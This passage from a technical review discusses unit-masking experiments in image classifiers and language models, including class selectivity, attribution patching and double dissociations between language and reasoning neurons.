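The largest of 365 losses can look big by chance alone. Suppose masking a unit changes whether the network is right on 4% of the pictures, with gains and losses equally likely. Each class has 200 test pictures, so about 8 of them change, and the net change for a class has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ pictures, or 1.4 points. The largest loss among 365 classes would then typically be about three standard deviations, or 4 points. Losses of 10 points or more are too large to be noise of this kind.

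As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activation space at random, so that each new axis mixed many units, and erased one axis at a time. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than masking real units did. The uneven damage is therefore partly due to the units themselves, not just to the removal of any one direction.

They record a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so a positive correlation means that masking units with higher scores did less harm. Class selectivity correlates positively with the change in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found. It correlates negatively with the change in accuracy on the worst-hit class, so masking the more selective units did more harm there. A simpler measure, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights, predicted both kinds of damage.

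A unit's selectivity also partly predicted which class its removal would harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the unit's selectivity for every class, using units from three copies of the network. On two further copies, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

To measure how much a few units contribute to one class, the researchers masked the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class, then repeatedly added whichever unit reduced it most further. On average, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Masking a random series of units made almost no difference. This is good evidence that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that a selectivity ranking would find them, because the researchers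 picked each unit for the damage caused by masking it.

### Can masking a selective unit improve performance?

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, reported that removing selective units slightly improved classification. They silenced the neurons of AlexNet and VGG-19 one at a time in the two hidden layers that follow the convolutional layers. Each of these layers has 4,096 neurons. As in the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, more selective neurons tended to matter less:

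| Layer | AlexNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First fully connected layer | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| Second fully connected layer | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The entries are Spearman correlations between selectivity and the rise in loss. A negative correlation does not mean that removing selective neurons generally helps. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, silencing lowered the loss for 597 of the roughly 2,048 neurons with above-median selectivity, so only 29% of them fit the description in the paper's title. Silencing the typical neuron in this layer raised the loss, though by only 0.05%.

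For those 597 neurons, Kanda and colleagues found that silencing a neuron made the network worse at the category that neuron preferred and better at the other 999. The improvement was almost inevitable, because they had chosen neurons whose silencing lowered the total loss, and the preferred category supplies only one thousandth of the pictures. The decline is more informative, because it shows that a neuron can be useful for its preferred category even when removing it helps overall.

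A likely reason is that selective units also cause false alarms. A unit that responds to ladybirds may also respond weakly to tomatoes and push the network towards the wrong answer. Without the unit, the network recognises fewer ladybirds but makes fewer mistakes on tomatoes. The choice of test pictures may have affected the size of the benefit, since Kanda and colleagues used only the five pictures in each category that the networks classified best. When they deleted many neurons at once, the best-performing networks kept a mixture of selective and unselective neurons, and networks with only one kind did worse.

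Other experiments have found similar gains. In the MNIST network described above, silencing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) tested a transformer that processes sound. The researchers looked for neurons that were active for only a few classes, and silenced 26 that were active for both classical music and jazz. The network had recognised both genres perfectly before the neurons were silenced. Afterwards, it got better at recognising country and pop. Silencing 26 random neurons changed nothing.

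Kawamura and colleagues' second test gave a result more like the bed unit's. They silenced 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, and the network got worse at recognising both emotions, while its recognition of other emotions changed only slightly. Silencing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. The same method of choosing neurons therefore reduced performance on the expected classes in this test but improved performance on other classes in the first.

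### Differences between layers

Depth can account for part of the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by masking it. In the networks of Morcos and colleagues, selectivity increased from the early layers to the late ones, while masking did more damage in the early layers. Pooling all the units of a network can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity makes no difference among units of the same layer.

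Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation layer by layer. The early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed none. This would make sense if early units detect features such as edges, which many classes contain. Such a unit would have low class selectivity, but the network would use it to recognise almost every class.

Kanda and colleagues, however, found a clear negative correlation in the first fully connected layer, which comes late in AlexNet and VGG-19, and in most convolutional layers. They suggest that differences in network design or training may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

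The damage also doesn't always decline smoothly with depth. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also masked groups of similar feature maps in VGG-19, 10% of a layer at a time. Two of the 16 convolutional layers, both fairly deep, were much more vulnerable than the others. In another layer, masking 25% of the maps did little more damage than masking 10%. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), by contrast, found that the first layer of that language model was the most vulnerable. The study masked "universal" neurons, which have similar activations in separately trained copies of a model, and found that they mattered far more than the rest.

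A fair test of a ranking should therefore compare units within one layer, or draw as many random control units from each layer as there are top-ranked units in it. Otherwise the top-ranked units may seem important only because they are in an important layer.

### Training a network to be less selective

All these experiments mask units in a finished network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the loss:

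$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean class selectivity}$$

Training minimises this sum, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. The mean weights all the convolutional layers equally. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting points.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Reducing selectivity to 0.12 brought accuracy back to about its original level, and accuracy kept falling once selectivity dropped below 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even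 at the smallest setting, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked that the selectivity had not moved into combinations of units. They concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

This conclusion is about what a network needs in order to learn, which can differ from what it uses once trained. Suppose a bird classifier has one unit that responds only to robins, and its later layers have learned to rely on that unit. Masking the unit makes the network fail on robins. A new copy of the network, trained with a penalty on selectivity, may learn to recognise robins from several units that each respond to many species, such as one for red breasts and another for thin beaks. The second network might be just as accurate, which would show that a network can learn to recognise robins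 without a robin unit. Masking that unit in the first network would still do the same damage.

Masking can also make a unit seem less important than it is. If two units both respond to robins, removing either may have no effect, even though the network needs one of them. Leavitt and Morcos cite this redundancy as a reason not to rely on masking single units. Their own method avoids the problem, but its penalty changes weights throughout the network, so selectivity may not be the only cause of the better accuracy. They tested only image classifiers, on fairly small image datasets.

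### Units sensitive to shape or texture

Kharyuk and colleagues ranked units by their sensitivity to a property of the input, rather than by class selectivity. Islam and colleagues also tested this kind of ranking. They ranked the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet50 by how much information each had about shape or about texture, and then set the top 100, 200 or 300 to zero.

They measured the damage with a small additional network, called a read-out, which they had trained to mark the area of an object using only these 2,048 units. In one version the read-out had to find the object's outline, and in another it also had to name the object at every point. The score is the overlap between the marked area and the true one, divided by the area that the two cover together. Islam and colleagues did this for a network trained on ordinary photographs and for one trained on repainted photographs,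 in which texture is no guide to the class. These are the scores after the removal of 300 units, in per cent:

| Units removed | Ordinary photographs: outline | Ordinary photographs: outline and name | Repainted photographs: outline | Repainted photographs: outline and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
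| Residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

"Residual" units are those assigned to everything other than shape and texture, such as colour and lighting. If the shape units served shape in particular, removing them should harm performance on the outlines much more than removing the other units. In the network trained on ordinary photographs, removing the shape units lowered performance by 9.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the texture units. But removing the residual units lowered it by 7.7 points, nearly as much as removing the shape units. In the network trained on repainted photographs, removing the texture units did the most harm to performance on the outlines, although removing the shape units had done more harm when 200 units were removed.

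Islam and colleagues concluded that shape and texture units matter more than residual ones, and that the network trained on repainted photographs relies more on its shape units. The scores for outline and name support the first claim with 300 units masked, but the differences are small compared with the damage that all three masks did. The second claim is also uncertain because the two networks may have had different read-outs. Their starting scores match those that the researchers report elsewhere for a one-layer read-out on the ordinary network and a three-layer read-out on the one trained on repainted photographs, so the latter's greater fragility may come partly from its read-out.

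In a separate test, they kept only the top-ranked units and trained new read-outs on them. Texture units then worked better than shape units in the network trained on ordinary photographs, and shape units worked better in the other network. This difference is clearer, but it shows only what information the units contain, which the original read-out may not have used.

### Units sensitive to adversarial changes

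Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with units that respond strongly to adversarial changes. They took a VGG-16 network with 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the activations of the most sensitive 10% of its units by a factor below 1. At a factor of about 0.7, the network could hardly classify even unaltered images. It still worked at 0.7 when they instead damped the same number of units chosen at random from the less sensitive ones, averaging the results over three draws.

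So units that react strongly to an attack are also important for ordinary images. With very mild damping (a factor of 0.95), the two networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, and the one with damped sensitive units resisted attacks better. This advantage disappeared with stronger damping because that network was losing its ability to classify anything.

However, the comparison does not control for activation size. The sensitivity score measures absolute change, so it favours units with large activations. Suppose one unit's activations range from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, and an attack shifts each by a tenth of its range. The first unit's score is then ten times the second's. Multiplying both units' activations by 0.7 removes up to 3 from the first and up to 0.3 from the second. Damping the sensitive units may therefore have done more damage simply because it changed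 the next layer's input more. Choosing control units with similarly large activations would have tested this.

The same issue affects another result in the study. In the last hidden layer, a unit's sensitivity had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 with its contribution to the wrong answer on adversarial images. The researchers calculated that contribution by multiplying the unit's activation by its weight for the wrong class, so large activations tend to raise both scores.

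### Three rankings of the same neurons

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) directly compares selectivity, sensitivity and attribution in SARMAE, a transformer that fills in hidden parts of radar images. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes the same field look different in two pictures. The researchers generated artificial scenes, so they had a clean and a noisy version of each.

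They then used activation patching to repair neurons instead of damaging them, replacing activations on the noisy image with those from the clean version. They measured how well the filled-in pixels correlated with the true ones, and what share of the loss the repair won back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{repaired}} - r_{\text{noisy}}}{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{noisy}}}$$

On one set of 72 scenes, the correlation was 0.951 for clean images, 0.678 for noisy ones and 0.801 after 64 neurons were repaired. The repair therefore recovered $0.123$ of the $0.273$ lost to noise, or 45%.

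Singh and Krishna found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle over similar-looking patterns. Repairing them made the reconstructions slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5%). Most of these neurons tracked the skewed distribution of brightness values that speckle produces, which is little help in reconstructing the scene.

Sensitivity, here the average absolute difference between a neuron's clean and noisy activations, did better, at least in this model. Attribution, calculated as in attribution patching, did best. The researchers also tested a second transformer, trained on ordinary photographs, with two ways of scaling its input. The table gives the recovery for equal numbers of neurons from the same layer:

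| Ranking | SARMAE, 64 neurons | Second model, first scaling, 32 neurons | Second model, second scaling, 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 44.7% | 18.0% | 12.1% |
| Sensitivity | 29.1% | −1.1% | 4.4% |
| Three random sets | 0.2% to 5.1% | 0.7% to 0.9% | 0.0% to 0.4% |

Sensitivity predicted which neurons mattered most when masked fairly well in SARMAE but poorly in the second model. Attribution has a built-in advantage because it uses the gradient of the score that the test measures. But the researchers ranked the neurons on one set of scenes and tested them on another, so the advantage doesn't come only from fitting the test data.

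They also checked whether the size of the repair explained the result, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. They gave the 64 attribution-ranked neurons clean activations from the right scene or from a different one, scaled so that both changed the layer's output by the same amount. Recovery was 44.4% with the right scene and −20.2% with the wrong one. The neurons and the size of the change were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the information about the scene.

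Damaging these 64 neurons also had an effect. Replacing their activations on clean images with the neurons' means lowered the correlation by 0.042, while none of six control sets lowered it by more than 0.002. But repairing the same neurons did not help when the model was used for a different task, classifying land cover. Repairing all of the first feed-forward layer improved average precision on that task by 4.28 points, whereas repairing only the 64 neurons changed it by −0.19 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A neuron's importance therefore depends on the task as well as on the network.

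### One unit or many?

The effects of single units can be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated the importance of neurons for reasoning twice, using separate halves of the data. For single neurons, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.059, so a neuron that seemed important in one half was hardly more likely than other neurons to seem important in the second. The correlation rose to 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100.

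This limits how well any ranking can perform. Even a perfect predictor of true importance has an expected correlation with the noisy estimates from one half of only about the square root of this figure, and $\sqrt{0.059}$ is about 0.24. This standard statistical result is approximate for rank correlations, but it shows why a weak correlation for single units may reflect poor measurement as much as a poor ranking. Image classifiers are smaller and their units may be easier to measure, but the 0.095 on MNIST would be easier to interpret if we knew how well the damage scores agreed between two halves of the test set.

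Masking groups of units can also reverse the conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, which confirmed that a single unit's selectivity is only weakly linked to the damage caused by masking it. But when the researchers masked units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial. One explanation is that selective units can stand in for each other. In the MNIST network described earlier, masking two neurons together sometimes did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

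*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that masking 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total, lowered performance by 17.8%. The researchers chose neurons whose estimated impact was much higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, than on random text. Masking 28 random neurons, or 28 with a high average impact, made almost no difference. The selective neurons mattered more than those with a high average impact, which is the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues found. But this is not a direct test of the earlier result, because the neurons were selective for a whole task and the researchers masked all 28 together.

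Masking more units can make the comparison with random units less clear, because random damage also grows with the size of the mask. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ranked the units of language models by their response to grammar and tested the models on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. Masking the top 0.5% of units lowered the score by 5.34%, which is 5.5 times as much as masking a random 0.5% (0.97%). Masking the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, only 1.2 times as much as masking a random 5% (12.72%).

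The best mask for testing a ranking is therefore large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough to leave the rest of the network working. Kharyuk and colleagues masked the top-ranked 10% to 50% of activations in a layer. If image classifiers behave like these language models, masks of that size could do similar damage whether or not the top-ranked units were the right ones.

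## Can masking separate groups of units that serve different functions?

In some networks, masking can separate groups of units that serve different functions. The best evidence comes from large language models. Masking the neurons that matter most for grammar harms performance on grammar much more than on reasoning, and masking those that matter most for reasoning does the reverse. The separation is clear between language and formal reasoning such as arithmetic, but weak for reasoning about other people. Studies that chose which units to mask in other ways found a selective effect in only one direction, or none.

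### Early evidence from vision

The human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) asked whether this could be a good way to recognise both faces and other things. They trained convolutional networks on faces, on objects, or on both. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects. In a network trained on both, they ranked the filters by their importance for each task, silenced the top-ranked ones for one task at a time, and tested both tasks. The network had split into one system for faces and another for objects, although nothing in its design required this. The degree of separation varied for other visual categories.

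This was a test for double dissociation, which guards against the possibility that one task is simply more fragile than the other. To put that possibility in a formula, suppose that masks differ only in how much general damage they do, and tasks only in how fragile they are. Write $m_A$ for the severity of mask A and $r_1$ for the fragility of task 1, so that the drop in accuracy is $D(A,1) = m_A r_1$. Then

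$$\frac{D(A,1)}{D(A,2)} = \frac{r_1}{r_2} = \frac{D(B,1)}{D(B,2)}$$

We can't calculate either ratio from a single drop in accuracy, and we can calculate only one from a single dissociation. In a double dissociation, one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, which no choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$ can produce. The same conclusion holds without the multiplication, as long as every mask harms the more fragile task more. Still, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that single-lesion experiments can mislead researchers about causes even when they produce a double dissociation.

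Some networks show only half of the pattern. In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, Tamura (2024) built a network whose convolutional layers run in parallel streams, with each stream's function learned during training. In most of the trained copies, colour and shape ended up in different streams. Deleting the colour stream lowered accuracy on animate images, while deleting the shape stream lowered it on both animate and inanimate images, so neither deletion affected inanimate images alone. The results are therefore consistent with a network in which the shape stream matters for all images and the colour stream matters only for those whose classification is easier to disrupt. Tamura also built the separate streams into the network, so training only had to divide functions between them.

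Dobs and colleagues started with two functions and looked for the units behind them, whereas Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the units first, in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They treated a network as a web of neurons or channels, linked either by the size of the weights between them or by how closely their activations correlate. They then used spectral clustering to divide this web into groups with strong links inside each group. To test a group, they silenced its units in one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from silencing 19 random sets of the same size in the same layer.

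The two measures of damage were the drop in overall accuracy and the gap between the drops for the worst-hit and least-hit classes. The score $2x/(x+\mu)$ compares a group's damage $x$ with the average damage $\mu$ from the random sets, and is 1 when the two are equal. For a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, with groups based on weights across the whole network, the average score was 1.205 for the drop in accuracy and 0.790 for the gap between classes. These scores correspond to about 1.5 times the accuracy loss of a random set and about 0.65 times the gap. On average, masking a group therefore reduced accuracy more than masking random units did, but the loss was spread more evenly over the classes.

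VGG-16 was the most favourable case. In ResNet18, masking the average group did slightly less damage than masking a random set, though more groups than expected were unusually important. In all the networks, the groups rarely specialised in particular classes.

The groups did seem to specialise in something, though. Hod and colleagues generated images designed to excite all the units in a group at once, and did the same for random sets of units. In most of the networks, the images excited the groups more strongly than the random sets. The units in a group therefore tend to respond to related features. A group that responds to fur, for example, would matter for dogs, cats and bears, so a test that compares classes would miss what its units have in common. To find a double dissociation, one needs to test functions that match how the network divides its work, and it is hard to know those functions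 in advance.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues took their list of functions from neuroscience. Brain imaging has identified largely separate networks for language, for demanding formal problems, for predicting how objects behave, and for understanding other people's minds. Han and colleagues assigned each of their 46 tasks to one of four matching domains:

- Language (8 tasks) includes agreement between words, as in "this man" and "these men", and forming the plural of invented nouns.
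- Formal reasoning (20 tasks) includes arithmetic, logic, sorting numbers and predicting the output of short computer programs.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks) includes predicting whether an object will float or sink, and whether it will bounce or break.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks) includes working out what somebody wants, whether they are someone's boss, and whether an action is moral.

Many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so their assignment to domains is partly a hypothesis. On average, the models answered both versions of a problem correctly in 81% to 85% of pairs, depending on the domain, where guessing would give 25%.

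Without masking anything, the researchers first checked whether similar tasks share top-ranked neurons. For every pair of tasks, they took each task's top 0.1% of neurons by attribution patching and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

An index of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, and 3.0% means about 6%. So even within a domain, most of the top neurons differ from task to task. Tasks from different domains still share far more than chance would produce, since two random sets would have only 0.1% of their neurons in common, for an index of 0.05%. The top neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the chance level, but even if they all lay in a tenth of the layers, the index expected by chance would be only about 0.5%.

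The overlaps nevertheless follow the domains closely. Han and colleagues had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by overlap alone. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the four domains was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance.

They then masked each task's top neurons by counterfactual replacement and tested the model on every other task. On average, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they were not. The table gives the results by domain. The overlaps are Jaccard indices in per cent, and the other figures are losses of accuracy in percentage points:

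| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks when its neurons are masked | Loss on other domains' tasks when its neurons are masked | Loss on its tasks when other domains' neurons are masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
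| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language comes closest to a double dissociation. Masking language neurons barely affects the other domains, and language performance changes little when their neurons are masked. Formal reasoning is also clearly distinct. Social reasoning is not, because masking neurons from other domains impairs it nearly half as much as masking its own. Neither of the two comparisons for social reasoning was statistically significant ($p = 0.074$ and $p = 0.146$).

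The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning. With 20 tasks, that domain supplies $20 \times 19 = 380$ of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain, while language supplies 56 and the other two supply 72 each:

$$\frac{380 \times 32.0 + 56 \times 20.4 + 72 \times 16.0 + 72 \times 7.9}{580} \approx 25.9$$

If each domain counted equally, the loss would be 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them. The difference is still large, but the typical domain looks less separate than it does in the headline figure.

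Some formal tasks are also very similar to each other. Eight of them cover every combination of adding or multiplying, two numbers or three, and digits or words. Masking the neurons for "132 − 129" would probably also impair performance on "149 + 577 + 205". But these near-duplicates don't explain all the overlap within the formal domain, because arithmetic and computer code also share many more neurons with each other than either does with physical reasoning.

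The pattern held in all six models. Masking lowered scores by 18 to 26 points within domains and by 2 to 4 points across them. However, the pattern depends on keeping the mask small. When Han and colleagues masked the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six, scores fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

### Do the neurons follow the reasoning or the wording?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, such as words for feelings in problems about people and words for materials in problems about objects. The neurons might therefore reflect a text's topic, even if the model did no separate social or physical reasoning.

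Han and colleagues tested this possibility first with GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

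GPT-2's top neurons overlapped 2.67 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Nearly all of the extra overlap within domains came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only marginally significant. GPT-2 represents the meanings of words for feelings and materials, so Han and colleagues argue that differences in meaning are not enough to produce the four domains.

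This is a helpful check on the method because it shows that the datasets and scoring don't create the domains by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about wording. If a model barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem, attribution patching has little to measure, and the top neurons may be mostly noise. That would hide any grouping, whether by topic or by kind of reasoning. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so it differs from them in much more than its ability to solve the tasks.

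The second check was more direct. Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts are, without using any neurons' activations, and sorted the tasks into four groups by that similarity instead:

| What the tasks are sorted by | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Overlap of top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings from SBERT, a model trained to judge similarity of meaning | 0.39 |
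| Average of general-purpose word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| Average of Qwen2.5-32B's own word vectors, before any processing | 0.04 |

Similarity of wording thus recovers some of the domains, but much less well than the neurons do. The researchers also ran regressions that controlled for prompt similarity, and belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap with all four similarity measures. But the coefficient for shared domain was only 0.14 when they controlled for SBERT embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. SBERT is the only one of the four that takes whole sentences into account, so a better measure of meaning might shrink the effect further.

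Tasks can also share a layout. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks include two solved examples before the question. This could be one reason physical reasoning overlaps most with other domains. Researchers could separate topic from reasoning more cleanly by comparing, for example, a grammar task about people's feelings with a social task that uses the same vocabulary. If masking social neurons harmed only the social task, the shared vocabulary could not be responsible.

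### Masks that push towards the wrong answer

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues used counterfactual replacement, which removes information about the original problem and adds information about a different one. If the problem is "86 + 15", activations taken from "86 + 16" support 102 instead of 101.

Suppose that a group of neurons adds $c$ to the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong answer, and that the rest of the network adds $r$. On the paired problem, where the answers change places, the same neurons contribute $-c$. If their mean contribution over both versions is zero, then

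$$\text{intact} = r + c, \qquad \text{mean replacement} = r, \qquad \text{counterfactual replacement} = r - c$$

The model answers correctly as long as the gap is positive. With $r = 1$ and $c = 2$, the gap is 3 in the intact model, 1 with mean activations and −1 with counterfactual activations. The model can therefore solve the problem without any information from these neurons, but it fails when they supply the wrong information. A large drop under counterfactual replacement shows that the neurons carry the relevant difference and that the model uses it, but it does not show that the model would fail without them.

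Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two other replacements. Each cell gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in other domains, in percentage points:

| Masked neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
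| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Averaged over the four domains, masking lowers performance within a domain by 18.3 points with counterfactual replacement, 4.5 with mean replacement and 5.0 with zero replacement. About three quarters of the damage in the main experiment therefore seems to come from inserting misleading information. Without that information, masking physical or social neurons lowers performance by less than 4 points, so the model can do nearly as well without any one task's top neurons in these domains. This may be because the mask covers only a thousandth of the neurons and others serve the same function.

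The other two replacements also avoid a weakness of counterfactual replacement, which can't detect that a model needs a neuron if the neuron has the same activation on both versions of a problem. For example, a neuron that detects that the word "equals" calls for an answer would have the same activation for "86 plus 15 equals" and "86 plus 16 equals". Swapping the two activations would change nothing, even if the model could not do arithmetic without that neuron. The tiny losses across domains could therefore mean either that reasoning does not need the language neurons or that their activations don't change between two versions of a reasoning problem.

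Zeroing does change such a neuron, yet it lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, which makes it much more likely that those domains really were spared. The selectivity of the damage therefore holds under all three replacements, although its size varies. For language, zeroing did about 12 times as much damage within the domain as outside it.

To see what kinds of errors the masks cause, the researchers also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from a fresh one, after setting the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning to zero. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when its language neurons were masked, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were masked. This illustrates a double dissociation in ordinary writing, but it is based on a single question.

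### Language units found with a brain-imaging test

Earlier attempts to find such groups had mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas in a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, all twelve words long, and selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences. Each unit was one number in the output of a transformer block, which consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, whereas Han and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block has 131,072 such units.

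Masking the top 1% of units severely impaired the models' language. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", a masked Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1% masked instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models and three collections of language tests, masking even the top 0.125% lowered scores by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

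This is strong evidence that the units are necessary for language. The comparison with random units cannot show that they serve only language, because a model that answers "foolfoolfool" will presumably fail at word problems too. The language neurons of Han and colleagues are better evidence of that, since masking them barely affected reasoning. The damage was also uneven among language tests. Performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable than on deciding whether a passage answers a question.

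AlKhamissi and colleagues then applied the procedure to reasoning and to social understanding. Masking the selected units caused significantly more damage than masking random units in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four of the ten for social understanding.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find social units, they compared activations on ten stories about a person with an outdated belief and ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require keeping track of old information, but only the first requires thinking about someone's mind. To find mathematics units, they compared activations on hard and easy sums. They set the top-ranked 1% of units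 to zero and, as controls, did the same to the lowest-ranked 1% and to 15 random selections of units.

Masking the top-ranked units lowered performance no more than masking the controls, and on one set of mathematics problems, masking the lowest-ranked units lowered it significantly more. On all three tests of social understanding, masking the units selected for mathematics lowered performance more than masking those selected for social understanding, which is the opposite of what a double dissociation requires. This can't be because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others, since each comparison is between two masks on the same task.

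Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stories and sums were too few and too narrow, and that a block's output may be the wrong place to look for such groups. Both seem plausible. Ranking more than a hundred thousand units using only 20 stories will probably put many at the top by chance. Each number in a block's output also feeds every later block, so it is likely to serve many purposes at once.

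Several other differences could explain why Han and colleagues found a clearer separation. They scored neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas the brain-imaging procedure measures only how strongly units respond. Their test problems were also short and similar in form to those they used for the ranking, while Jamaa and colleagues tested their models on longer stories and varied mathematics problems. The replacement value is a less likely explanation, because the separation between domains in Qwen2.5-32B remained when Han and colleagues used zeros. Applying both rankings to the same neurons and tests could show which difference matters.

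### A network that repeats words

People seem to have two ways of repeating a word they hear. They can retrieve a familiar word from memory, or assemble an unfamiliar one sound by sound. Some patients with brain damage have trouble mainly with retrieval, and others mainly with assembly. This double dissociation is a major reason psychologists think there are two separate routes.

*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two routes also develop in a recurrent network. The network's encoder takes in a word's sounds one at a time, and its decoder reproduces them. After training on the 30,000 most frequent English words, the network correctly repeated every real word in the test and 97.25% of invented words such as "quab".

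They then silenced one unit at a time, producing 128 damaged versions of the network, and tested each on 800 real and 400 invented words. Every damaged version made similar numbers of errors on both, with slightly more on invented words, and no unit mattered more for real words. If the network had two separate routes, damage to some units should have mainly affected real words, and damage to others mainly invented ones.

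At best, this is a single dissociation, and Dager and colleagues say there may be no dissociation at all. General fragility easily explains the result, because the intact network made errors only on invented words, so almost any damage would be expected to affect those first. But the test could also have missed a real separation. If a route is spread over twenty units, silencing one may have little effect, and most of the damaged versions did make errors on fewer than 20% of the words. Masking groups of units, as in the language-model studies, might give a different result.

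Silencing unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80% for both real and invented words. The unit seems to help the network keep going until a word is finished. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this from a general role in representing words, but the pattern of errors can. Errors rose far more for long words than for short ones, and the network lost its usual advantage on the last sounds of a word because it tended to stop too early.

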